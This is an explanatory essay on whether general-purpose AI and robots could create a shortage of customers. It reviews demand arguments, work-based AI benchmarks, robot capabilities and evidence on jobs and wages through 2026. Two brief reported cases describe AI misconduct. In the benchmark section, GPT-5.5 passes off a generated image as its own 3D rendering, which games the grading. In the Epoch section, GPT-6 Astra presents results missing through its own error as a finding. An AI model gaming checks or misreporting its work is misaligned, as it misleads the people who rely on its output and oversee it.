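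The main version of the model assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend some of their profits there, the problem shrinks but usually remains. If owners spent half, ten firms would behave as though there were only five or six.

The model is less convincing for a whole economy. It covers one industry, holds other spending fixed, and includes no central bank that responds when sales fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at one industry understates the damage, because workers who lose their jobs also buy less from other industries. But owners can spend or invest their extra profits in those industries. Across the economy, the size of the gap depends on how much less owners spend than workers, as in the 60/40 example.

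Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for mass layoffs that coincide with falling profits, a combination that would be hard to explain without this effect. They acknowledge that job losses have not reached the necessary scale. Recent American figures don't fit the pattern either, because a record low labour share in a growing economy means income from property is rising.

### Where the missing spending could come from

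Economists usually reply that owners can invest the money they do not spend on consumption, or lend it to others, so it need not disappear from the economy. If too few people want to borrow, interest rates fall until more do. Central banks and governments can help with the usual remedies for a slump, such as rate cuts, tax cuts and public works.

The 1964 committee answered this argument by saying that the industrial system had no adequate way to turn potential demand into actual purchases. Unemployment fell over the next few years, after a tax cut and then war spending, which suggests that the system did have an adequate way to do this.

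In a comment on LessWrong, Ford raises a different objection, that investment cannot replace consumers for long because businesses invest only if they expect to sell more later. Ford (2013) argues in *Why the Robot Revolution May Turn Out Worse than you Think* that every chain of business purchases has to end with a person or a government that wants the product for its own sake, so a car factory's robot will stop if nobody buys cars.

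Owners of capital are customers too, as the economist Robin Hanson argued against Ford in *Take Both Econ Tech Seriously*, on Overcoming Bias. If labour receives less of the income from production, capital receives more, and "producers can focus on giving the rich what they want". Hanson thought extreme inequality might be wrong and politically dangerous, but he saw no reason why it should make production collapse.

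Rich households already account for much of consumer spending. Ford wrote in *Rise of the Robots* that the top 5 per cent of American households did nearly 40 per cent of the spending (quoted in Conjectures and Refutations, *Rise of the robots is crap*, 2016). By that figure, which is at least a decade old, the average household in the top 5 per cent spent about 13 times as much as the average household in the other 95 per cent.

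Ford cites the figure as a sign that the mass market is weakening, but it also supports Hanson, because it means firms can earn much of their revenue from a small group. It doesn't show what fraction of any extra income that group would spend, and that fraction determines the size of the gap.

The American labour share has fallen by about 11 percentage points since early 2000 without a permanent shortage of customers. Ford's explanation for the years before the financial crisis is that households borrowed to keep up their spending. Borrowing can hide a shortfall in income for some years, but the debts make a later fall in wages more dangerous.

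### When the usual remedies might fail

Central banks have less power when interest rates are already close to zero. If firms would borrow the missing 10 only at an interest rate of minus 2 per cent, ordinary rate cuts may not be enough, because savers can hold cash instead of accepting a loss. The government can still spend the money or give it to households, but a legislature usually has to agree. Ford says government cannot be the answer to weak demand in the long run, but he does not explain why. His own proposal, a guaranteed income funded partly by taxes on robot owners, would itself depend on government.

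The speed of automation also matters. In reply to Hanson, Ford imagined a breakthrough that raised the share of jobs done by machines from 25 to 75 per cent within four years, a pace he took from one of Hanson's papers. In his scenario, unemployment passes 15 per cent and then 20 per cent. People who still have jobs expect to lose them, so they save more, and firms with falling sales put off investment. Factories that serve ordinary households cannot switch at once to making what the rich want. Consumption and investment could therefore fall together, even if owners would eventually have spent enough to sustain demand.

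Debt makes a fast change worse because loan payments do not fall with wages. Suppose a household earns $60,000 and pays $18,000 a year on its mortgage. If its income drops by a quarter to $45,000, the money left for everything else falls from $42,000 to $27,000, or by 36 per cent. In Ford's scenario, many people stop repaying their loans, partly because they expect to lose their jobs and partly because they doubt that lenders could evict everyone. Banks that suffer heavy losses lend less, just when the economy needs more borrowing to sustain spending.

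Hanson conceded that a sudden, unexpected change would be disruptive, but denied that production had to fall. Ford answered with a graph of American output during the 2008–09 recession, when it fell well below what the economy could have produced. That recession shows a financial crisis can leave firms short of customers for a time. It is weaker evidence for Ford's permanent downward spiral, because the economy recovered.

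### Poorer workers and later generations

*Robots Are Us* (2019), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff, Guillermo LaGarda and Jeffrey Sachs, also concludes that smart machines could leave people unable to buy what the machines produce. In the paper, this could happen because the economy saves too little, whereas in the 60/40 example owners save more than anyone invests.

*Robots Are Us* models an economy with high-tech workers, who write software, and low-tech workers, who are better at dealing with people. Everyone works when young and lives on savings when old. Software lasts, so code written by one generation competes with the programmers of the next. If those programmers' pay falls, young people save less, and the economy has less physical capital to combine with the code. Under some conditions, "today's supply reduces tomorrow's demand" and everyone is worse off in the long run.

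Sachs and Kotlikoff had described a simpler version in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*. Machines lower the wages of young unskilled workers, who then save less and invest less in their own skills. The next generation starts with less capital and training, so its wages are lower still. The decline eventually levels off, but each generation may be worse off than the one before.

These results depend on who saves. In the simpler version, the old own the capital, spend their whole gain and leave nothing to their children. If rich owners reinvested much of their profits or left them to their heirs, capital would be less likely to shrink. Sachs and colleagues note that a shift of income from labour to capital would probably have little effect in a model with one household that lives forever, because that household would receive both.

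In these models, a lack of purchasing power can still persist after the kind of slump a central bank could treat. Lower interest rates would not fix a shortage of saving. Benzell and colleagues find that well-designed redistribution can prevent the decline, but that blunter measures, such as restricting the labour supply, can make it worse. In *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, Kotlikoff has since applied the argument to generative AI, which he expects to benefit people alive now at the expense of later generations.

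### An economy that serves its owners

Investment that fills the gap in demand may do little for workers. Monthly Review's *Beyond Automation* (1964) claimed that about 70 per cent of the gain from that year's tax cut had gone into automation equipment, which was itself made in automated plants, so the money bypassed workers. The essay gave no source for the figure, and American employment rose strongly over the next year. With general-purpose machines, however, this effect could become important, because machines could build most of the new machines.

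Suppose the owners of machines worth 400 can produce 100 a year without workers. They consume 60 and use 40 to build more machines, which increases the stock by 10 per cent, ignoring wear and tear. If this continues, after ten years output reaches about 259 and the owners' consumption about 156. The owners buy everything the machines produce, so firms have customers even if people who own no machines receive nothing.

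Ford quotes the economist Paul Krugman's description of a society that "grows ever richer" while all the gains go to whoever owns the robots. Ford thinks such a society would run out of customers. In *The Lights in the Tunnel*, he compares it to the slave states of the American South, where planters held most of the wealth and most people were poor. He acknowledges that this system lasted for more than two centuries, but attributes its survival to cotton exports, which brought in money from outside.

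But the planters valued exports because the proceeds bought things they wanted. Owners of general-purpose machines could have the machines make such things without a foreign market. Ford's example is therefore better evidence that extreme inequality can last than that it causes its own collapse.

*AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026) reports that Ford still thinks society will need a new way to get money to consumers. That need would exist even if firms had enough sales. In the 60/40 example, extra investment of 10 keeps output at 100, but workers receive 40 instead of 60. Taxing owners 20 and giving it to workers would restore both consumption and workers' incomes, provided the tax did not reduce investment.

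## How general today's AI systems and robots are

Models of full automation assume machines that can do every task, and no such machine exists in December 2026. But AI systems do many more kinds of desk work than they did a year ago, and several groups now measure this with tests built from paid work. There is less evidence about robots, and it is less encouraging.

### Tests built from paid work

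*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built from tasks in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. The tasks come from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, and expert graders compare the AI's work on each task with a professional's.

In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professional on 47 per cent of 220 tasks, CoinGeek reported. OpenAI's own GPT-5 did so on 38.8 per cent.

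Newer GDPval scores are hard to compare with those. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, which ranks models against each other using Elo ratings, the system used in chess, according to LLM Stats' *GDPval-AA*. CodingFleet reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1932 in June 2026 and its Opus 4.8 had 1890. Under the usual Elo formula, a 42-point gap means graders would prefer Fable 5's work about 56 per cent of the time. The ratings don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

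GDPval tasks are also small. The median task takes an expert 2.34 hours and comes with one reference file, according to *Joules-to-GDP* (2026). That paper adds 83 tasks with a median of four hours and six files.

The Remote Labor Index uses bigger pieces of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and Scale AI, a data company. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 freelancers on the website Upwork supplied 550 finished projects, and the researchers kept 240. The projects include architectural plans, animated advertisements, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200.

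Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. When the index was launched, the best system passed on 2.5 per cent of projects. Much of the failed work was amateurish, and some had missing files or videos that ended too soon.

Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. According to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026), Anthropic published a score of 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 in November, against 20.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe points out that the best score has doubled roughly every three months, but that this cannot continue because the maximum is 100 per cent.

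Part of the rise up to mid-2026 came from giving the AI more resources. The first systems could spend at most $30 on a project, while Fable 5 could spend $150 and had a second AI system to criticise its drafts. The extra spending improved the work, but $150 is not far below the $200 that the median client paid a person.

The results also depend on whether humans or an AI grade the work. An AI judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human graders passed only 6.25 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of rendering its own crude 3D model, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

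Even a perfect score on the index would leave much of the economy untested. The index excludes physical work, work with direct client contact such as tutoring, and work whose results take a long time to judge. It draws on 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index, GDPval and a third test, and concludes that their tasks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI could do a whole digital profession.

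Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to choosing tasks by share of GDP. Their test covers fields where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to find out where an expensive model is worth its price, but a poor way to measure generality, because displaced workers would look for jobs in the fields it leaves out.

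### Where AI is strongest

Software is the clearest case of AI doing long tasks. An engineer at the web company Vercel told Anthropic that Fable 5.2 had finished projects in a few days that his team had spent weeks on with other models. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Anthropic selected this testimonial for its launch. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also credits the model with software migrations that its engineers could not otherwise have done, and with taking 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check.

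On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a real open-source program is good enough to accept, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 per cent. It cost an average of $6.72 per task at a slightly lower setting. Few programmers would even look at a problem for that little, so reliability is a bigger obstacle than price here.

AI systems can also operate office software by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. This widens the range of jobs they can attempt, because nobody has to build a special connection to each program. On a test of such work, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The previous model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

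Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows a best score of 75.5 per cent on a set of multi-hour tasks from investment banking, corporate law and consulting. In June, Fable 5 scored only 13.3 per cent on a separate legal test. The models and the marking differ, so the two figures do not measure progress, but they are far enough apart that no single score should be read as the share of legal work that AI can do.

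### Where people are still involved

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported that AI was making 91.3 per cent of its code changes by September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026). But only 11.9 per cent of requests to add code were "fully autonomous", meaning people gave fewer than three rounds of instructions. In the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts.

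The 88 per cent is the share of changes with human involvement, which is a poor measure of how much work the people did. A change counts the same whether an engineer sent three short messages or rewrote half the program, so human effort per change could have dropped a great deal while the percentage stayed high. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent progress. That is consistent with the high percentage, since a tool can speed up a team that still has to direct it.

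Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do its staff's work by giving six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. Even so, Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of this work if a person had submitted it.

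The mistakes were often failures of judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' output, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. Someone who read only the write-up could easily have believed it, so a person who understands the experiment has to check.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the employee standard. Epoch is a small organisation whose staff do unusually open-ended work, so an office with more routine tasks might get better results.

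### From tasks to whole jobs

Nobody knows beforehand which projects AI will do well, so a person has to check them all. A score of 41 per cent on separate projects therefore does not mean that AI can replace 41 per cent of freelancers.

Suppose an AI system attempts every project first. A professional spends *c* hours checking the result and, if it is not good enough, does the whole project from scratch in *h* hours. If the AI succeeds with probability *p*, the professional spends on average

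*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*

hours per project. The table sets *h* at 11.5 hours, the median in the Remote Labor Index, and assumes that checking takes 1.5 hours. The first three success rates are the index's best scores at launch, in mid-2026 and in November 2026, and the last is hypothetical.

| AI success rate | Professional's hours per project | Change from working without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.7 | 11% more |
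| 15.8% | 11.2 | 3% less |
| 41.3% | 8.3 | 28% less |
| 90% | 2.7 | 77% less |

Below a success rate of about 13 per cent, the AI wastes more of the professional's time than it saves. The sixfold improvement from 2.5 to 15.8 per cent cuts the professional's time per project by about 12 per cent, to slightly less than the project would take without AI. The next rise, to 41.3 per cent, cuts it by another 26 per cent. This may partly explain why AI's test results have improved faster than its economic effects have grown. The example understates AI's usefulness in one way, because a professional can often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

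Jobs also include work that project briefs leave out, such as finding out what a client actually wants, noticing that a request is a mistake, and taking the blame when something goes wrong. If a machine takes over a fraction *a* of the hours in a job and its own time is negligible, one person can produce at most 1/(1 − *a*) times as much as before. The limit is four times as much at 75 per cent and twenty times at 95 per cent. This is known in computer science as Amdahl's law, and Huxiu applies it to AI research, where training runs take months no matter how fast the code is written.

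An employer still needs somebody to do the small share of the work that machines leave, but may not need many people. If machines do 95 per cent of the work, customers would have to buy twenty times as much to keep everyone in the occupation busy.

The share of work left to people can also shrink. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Hong and colleagues expect the same to happen with other tasks as AI meets the standard for each one. Checking could also be automated if AI judges learned to open the files and inspect them properly.

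The outlook is less clear for work where nobody can easily tell a good result from a bad one. AI developers can train a system against an automatic check, such as whether a program runs, but there is no such check for judging a new research direction or a difficult trade-off. Huxiu argues that using a substitute for such a check encourages systems to exploit gaps in the scoring, and the faked bathroom picture is a small example of this.

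On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate does not fall as projects take people longer, so employers cannot assume that the longest tasks will be the last ones left to people. AI finishes some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but in mid-2026 models still could not transcribe music or try out a real-time video game, both of which a skilled person can do quickly.

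### What makes a robot general

An industrial robot is usually an arm that repeats movements a technician programmed for one place on a production line. It can be much faster, stronger and more precise than a person, but it depends on the simplified surroundings that Autor described in car factories. When the product changes, technicians may have to write a new program and fit a new gripper.

A general-purpose robot would need to do many tasks with the same body. Humanoid robots have arms, legs and hands because buildings and tools suit the human body, but this shape alone does not make them general-purpose. A humanoid that only moves boxes between two conveyor belts, for example, is a special-purpose machine.

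It would also need one control model for all those tasks, meaning an AI program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Engineers often train such programs by demonstration, for example by guiding the robot through folding a shirt many times so that the program learns to reproduce the movements from the camera images. This is harder when the shirt, the table or the lighting is different. A robot that has practised in one kitchen may have learned little that applies to other kitchens, so a fair test puts it somewhere new.

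### Robots in demonstrations and at work

General AI models have begun to control robots without special training for the task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a video in which robots controlled by Fable 5.2 solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. The model also beat most AI systems built specifically to control robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. It scored 64.9 per cent, against 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, in tests Anthropic ran itself.

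A program that writes software and legal memos can also direct a pair of robot arms, which is real evidence of generality but weak evidence about paid work. A video of successful attempts doesn't show how often the robot fails, and a simulation involves no real breakage or motor wear. Hinchcliffe, who thinks AI threatens a great many jobs, also warns against equating skill in simulation with an actual fleet of humanoid robots.

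Robots still struggle in unpredictable surroundings outside laboratories and orderly factories, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The main exception is self-driving vehicles, which have reached mass deployment and have promising early safety records. They can handle busy streets, but driving is all they do, so they are closer to the tractor in Leontief's story than to a machine that could also do whatever job a displaced driver found next.

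Paid work demands a level of reliability that demonstrations do not. If a robot handles 500 objects an hour and succeeds 99 per cent of the time, it still fails five times an hour, and somebody has to be near enough to help. That person's wage can cost more than the robot. Roughly,

cost of an hour's human work = (robot's cost per hour + supervision per hour) / robot's speed relative to a person

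A robot's low purchase price is, by itself, weak evidence that it can do a job for less than a person. In an invented example, a $50,000 robot works at half a person's speed and runs 5,000 hours a year for three years, which comes to $3.33 an hour before power and repairs. If a supervisor paid $30 an hour can look after four robots, replacing an hour of human work costs about $21.70. If the supervisor can look after twenty, it costs about $9.70. Sales targets and factory plans are even weaker evidence, because a robot can leave the factory and still spend its days in demonstrations or collecting training data. Better evidence would be the hours that customers pay for, how often people have to step in, and the full cost of each finished task.

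### What would count as a general-purpose machine

The argument about jobs and income requires a machine that an employer could put into an unfamiliar job, including one that did not exist when the machine was built, with about as much explanation as a new recruit gets. The machine need not beat the best person at everything, but it would have to do the job for months with little supervision and for less than a person needs to live on. Enough of these machines would also have to be available, since comparative advantage leaves better-paid work for people while machine time is scarce.

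Tests with a fixed list of tasks can only partly show how general AI systems are. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its projects private so that developers cannot train on them, but these projects are still familiar kinds of work. A more direct test would be to track what work people do after losing work to AI, and see how soon the same systems could do that too.

A machine could also meet the standard for desk work alone. Office workers could then no longer avoid competing with it by moving to other office work, but they could still look for jobs in care, construction or repair, where they would compete with existing workers. Today's AI systems are much closer to meeting the standard for desk work than robots are to meeting it for physical work.

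## What automation has done to jobs and wages so far

No general-purpose machine exists yet, so the evidence on jobs and wages comes from more limited machines. Economists know most about industrial robots, which spread through factories in the 1990s and 2000s. Generative AI came into wide use only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its effects are harder to measure.

Industrial robots are usually defined as "multipurpose". Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) explain in *Robots and Jobs* that technicians can program them to do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packaging, without an operator. But they cannot serve customers or keep accounts, so for the argument about jobs and incomes they are special-purpose machines. About two-thirds of the cost of robots goes on specialists who install, program and maintain them.

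### Robots in American local economies

Between 1993 and 2007 American firms added about one industrial robot for every thousand workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the country into commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work, to test whether the zones most exposed to robots lost jobs compared with the others.

Simply comparing robots with jobs could mislead, because a factory with a full order book may buy robots and hire people at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo instead predicted each area's exposure from the industries it had before the robots arrived. In outline,

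predicted robots per worker = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per worker in that industry)

If car plants employ a fifth of a town's workers and car makers add 50 robots per thousand car workers, the town's predicted exposure is 10 robots per thousand workers, while a town with no factories has an exposure of zero. Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how fast each industry was adopting robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States. They used European data so that a purely American event, such as a slump in sales of American cars, could not distort the measure.

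They estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of an area's population in work by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 per cent, compared with an area without robots. That is about six jobs lost per robot. Some of these jobs were in shops, construction and personal services, which had fewer customers once factory workers lost income.

The national effect should be smaller. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere benefit, and a comparison between areas misses that gain. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to allow for this, so their national estimates depend on the model as well as the data. They estimated a loss of 3.3 jobs per robot and a 0.42 per cent fall in wages. At that rate, one robot per thousand workers would eliminate about a third of one per cent of jobs.

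The main risk in this design is that something else hit the same industries at the same time. Chinese imports are the most obvious possibility, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the industries adopting robots fastest were generally not the ones most exposed to imports or offshoring. The areas most exposed to robots had not been doing worse before 1990 either, and the results hold without the car industry. A shock that hit the same industry in every rich country could still bias their results, because using European data would not remove it.

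### Seventeen countries and Germany

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at work*, compared industries across 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 to see whether those that added more robots had faster growth in output per hour. To separate the effect of robots from other reasons for growth, they used the tasks people did in each industry before robots were common. An industry with many tasks that robots could later do had a technological reason to buy them, whether or not its sales were growing.

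They estimate that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, enough to make output per hour about 5 per cent higher after 14 years. An earlier account, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015), reported that wages rose too and that robots had no significant effect on total hours worked, but it also reported signs that low-skilled workers lost out.

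Germany is a useful test because it had far more robots than the United States. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) applied the American method to 402 German areas from 1994 to 2014, using robot adoption in seven other European countries as the outside measure. Predicted exposure in the average area rose by 4.6 robots per thousand workers. At the American local rate of six jobs lost per robot, that area would have lost about 28 jobs per thousand workers.

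Total employment hardly changed. Over the whole period, it grew about 0.16 percentage points more in an area with fairly high exposure to robots (higher than in three quarters of areas) than in one with fairly low exposure, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Robots reduced factory employment, but local service firms, especially those serving other businesses, added enough jobs to make up for the loss. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study by Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, estimated that loss at two manufacturing jobs per robot.

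Workers already in the factories became more likely to stay with their employer, often in a new and better-paid role. Young people starting their careers found fewer factory openings, and more of them went into services or to university. Average earnings barely changed, but workers who had to leave their plant lost a good deal of income and did not easily recover it.

### Why the three studies disagree

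Dauth and colleagues copied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method, so the different results for Germany and the United States probably reflect the two economies more than the statistical methods. The loss of factory jobs was about half as large in Germany, and it occurred mainly where unions were weak. Stronger unions may have pushed firms to retrain workers instead of dismissing them. Germany also exports much of what its factories make, so lower costs may have brought in foreign customers and protected some jobs.

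Graetz and Michaels's estimate is narrower because it covers 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing. It leaves out a barber who loses customers when a car plant cuts staff, and a German consultancy that hires when the plant becomes more productive. Dauth and colleagues point out that many people can move between jobs even when the overall effect is zero.

All three studies describe machines that left most work to people. German school-leavers could go into business services because welding robots could not do those jobs. If robots had been able to do them too, the same fall in factory hiring could have had a very different result.

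### The falling labour share

Workers' share of income was shrinking long before ChatGPT. In *Adjusting to Robots*, slides for a 2018 talk, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues noted that the labour share had fallen in most countries over the previous 30 years and that the causes remained uncertain, citing two papers that economists still debate.

In 2013 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed much of the fall in the labour share to cheaper equipment, especially computers, which gave firms a reason to use more capital and fewer people. David Autor and four co-authors instead emphasised "superstar" firms, very productive companies that spend little of their revenue on pay. As these companies win customers from other firms, the average labour share falls even if no individual firm changes how it works.

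The first explanation requires an elasticity of substitution above 1, which most estimates for whole economies do not support. Automation can lower labour's share even at a lower elasticity, because it moves tasks from people to machines instead of just making existing machines cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that American industries with more robots had lower labour shares and higher output per worker. Dauth and colleagues considered automation an important reason for the fall in labour's share in Germany, according to Böckler Impuls (2017), a magazine of a German trade-union foundation.

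Robots alone are unlikely to explain why labour's share of American income has fallen by about 11 percentage points since early 2000. There were few robots, and car makers used 38 per cent of them. Software has automated far more offices than robots have, and moving labour-intensive production abroad also lowers labour's share of income from the production that remains at home. These changes happened over the same decades, so economists cannot easily separate their effects. Generative AI can only have contributed to the most recent part of the fall.

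### Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The most closely watched study of AI and employment, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for employers of more than 26 million Americans. The study followed firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and together employed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers. It sorted occupations into five equal groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

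They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed jobs such as software development and customer service:

| Workers aged 22–25 | November 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two most exposed groups of occupations | 100 | 89 |
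| Three least exposed groups | 100 | 110 |

Young people's employment in exposed jobs fell by 11 per cent, from an index of 100 to 89. If it had grown as much as employment in less exposed jobs, it would have reached 110, so it is 19 per cent lower than it would have been.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly stopped hiring young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay hardly changed. Something similar happened to young Germans when factories bought robots.

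Brynjolfsson and colleagues also divided jobs by how people in them use AI, based on records of requests to Anthropic's Claude models. Young people's employment fell mainly in jobs where users tended to hand whole tasks to the AI. In jobs where users tended to have it help with their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced staff. One possible reason is that new graduates' knowledge comes mostly from textbooks and manuals, and AI reproduces that kind of knowledge better than the kind people gain through practice.

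The gap was 15 per cent in the first version of the data, which ran to July 2025, and has widened steadily since. A US Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that the new graduates most exposed to AI had employment rates 5 percentage points lower at first and earnings 13 per cent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026), Anthropic's researchers also found tentative evidence of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25.

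### Studies that found no clear disruption

Other economists have looked for the same effect in national surveys and found little sign of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite work by Martha Gimbel and co-authors at Yale's Budget Lab, among others, as evidence that exposed occupations as a whole have not shrunk much. That agrees with what Brynjolfsson's team found for workers of all ages.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August 2026 because many graduates look for their first job in summer. Unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two percentage points higher when it included people who said they wanted a job but were not looking,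 but this broader rate had not risen significantly either.

Both results can be right, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but took a job in a shop counts as employed in Fairlie and Wu's figures and is missing from the payroll study's count of young programmers. The national survey could also miss a moderate rise in graduate unemployment, since only a small fraction of its roughly 60,000 households include a recent graduate. The Census Bureau's finding of lower employment is harder to reconcile with Fairlie and Wu's results, although the Census Bureau paper focuses on the most exposed graduates.

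Studies also disagree about pay. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 for Apollo, an investment firm. They found no effect on employment, but real wage growth in the occupations most exposed to AI was 6.7 per cent lower after 2023. The effect was largest for low-paid workers, and top earners showed no significant change. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found fewer jobs for young workers but steady base pay. Edlich and Slok's result needs confirmation from other data, partly because low-wage workers' pay had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, and a return to normal could look like an effect of AI.

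### Rival explanations for the gap

Critics of the payroll study have suggested other causes (Fortune, 2026). Google economists blamed interest rates. When borrowing becomes expensive, firms postpone expansion, and most stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. That hurts young workers most because so many of them are looking for a first job. Other critics pointed to overhiring by technology firms during the pandemic, or to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners.

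Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether each of these could explain the gap. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, or when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates and how much of its work people can do from home. It also kept widening after interest rates peaked. Trade could affect office work too, since firms can send it abroad, but the pattern held when the researchers checked for outsourcing.

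The pandemic is a harder problem, because employment in exposed and less exposed jobs was already moving differently before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that by November 2022 the exposed jobs had roughly returned to their pre-pandemic position relative to the others, and that the later decline is therefore more than a correction.

Their case weakens most when they allow for how much schooling each occupation requires, because the gap then shrinks. Demand for young graduates may be falling for reasons unrelated to AI, or because AI can do what they learned. The payroll data don't show which explanation is right.

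The sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Summarizing the new results in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) add that estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe the results as patterns, not as proof that AI caused them.

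AI is still a plausible partial cause, because none of the rival explanations alone predicts that the decline would fall both on young workers and on jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI. How much AI contributed is unknown.

### The American labour market in late 2026

In November 2026, the US unemployment rate fell to 4.0 per cent from 4.1 per cent in October, and the number of payroll jobs fell by 6,000. Rainey (2026) reports these Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* and notes that analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000 jobs.

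A fall of 6,000 jobs is too small to mean anything by itself. The Bureau of Labor Statistics called employment "essentially unchanged" (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). Its survey can reliably detect only monthly changes of about 122,000 or more (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, release for October, 2026). Monthly figures in 2026 ranged from a loss of 156,000 in February to a gain of 214,000 in March (Brown, *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Over the year to September, employment grew slowly, by an average of 48,000 jobs a month.

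Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg, quoted by Rainey, called the report "awesomely strong" because nearly everyone who wants a job has one, so employers cannot add many more. Heather Long called it "shockingly weak" and said firms were neither hiring nor firing much. Pay partly supports Long's view. Employers who are short of workers usually raise wages, but hourly pay rose 3 per cent over the year while prices rose 3.7 per cent, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7 per cent less than a year before.

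CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers to hold back on hiring. AI is also adding some jobs for now. Rainey credits AI investment with helping manufacturing, which gained 13,000 jobs in November.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. That averages about 5,000 a month, in a country where 3.2 million people were unemployed in October because they had lost a job or finished a temporary one.

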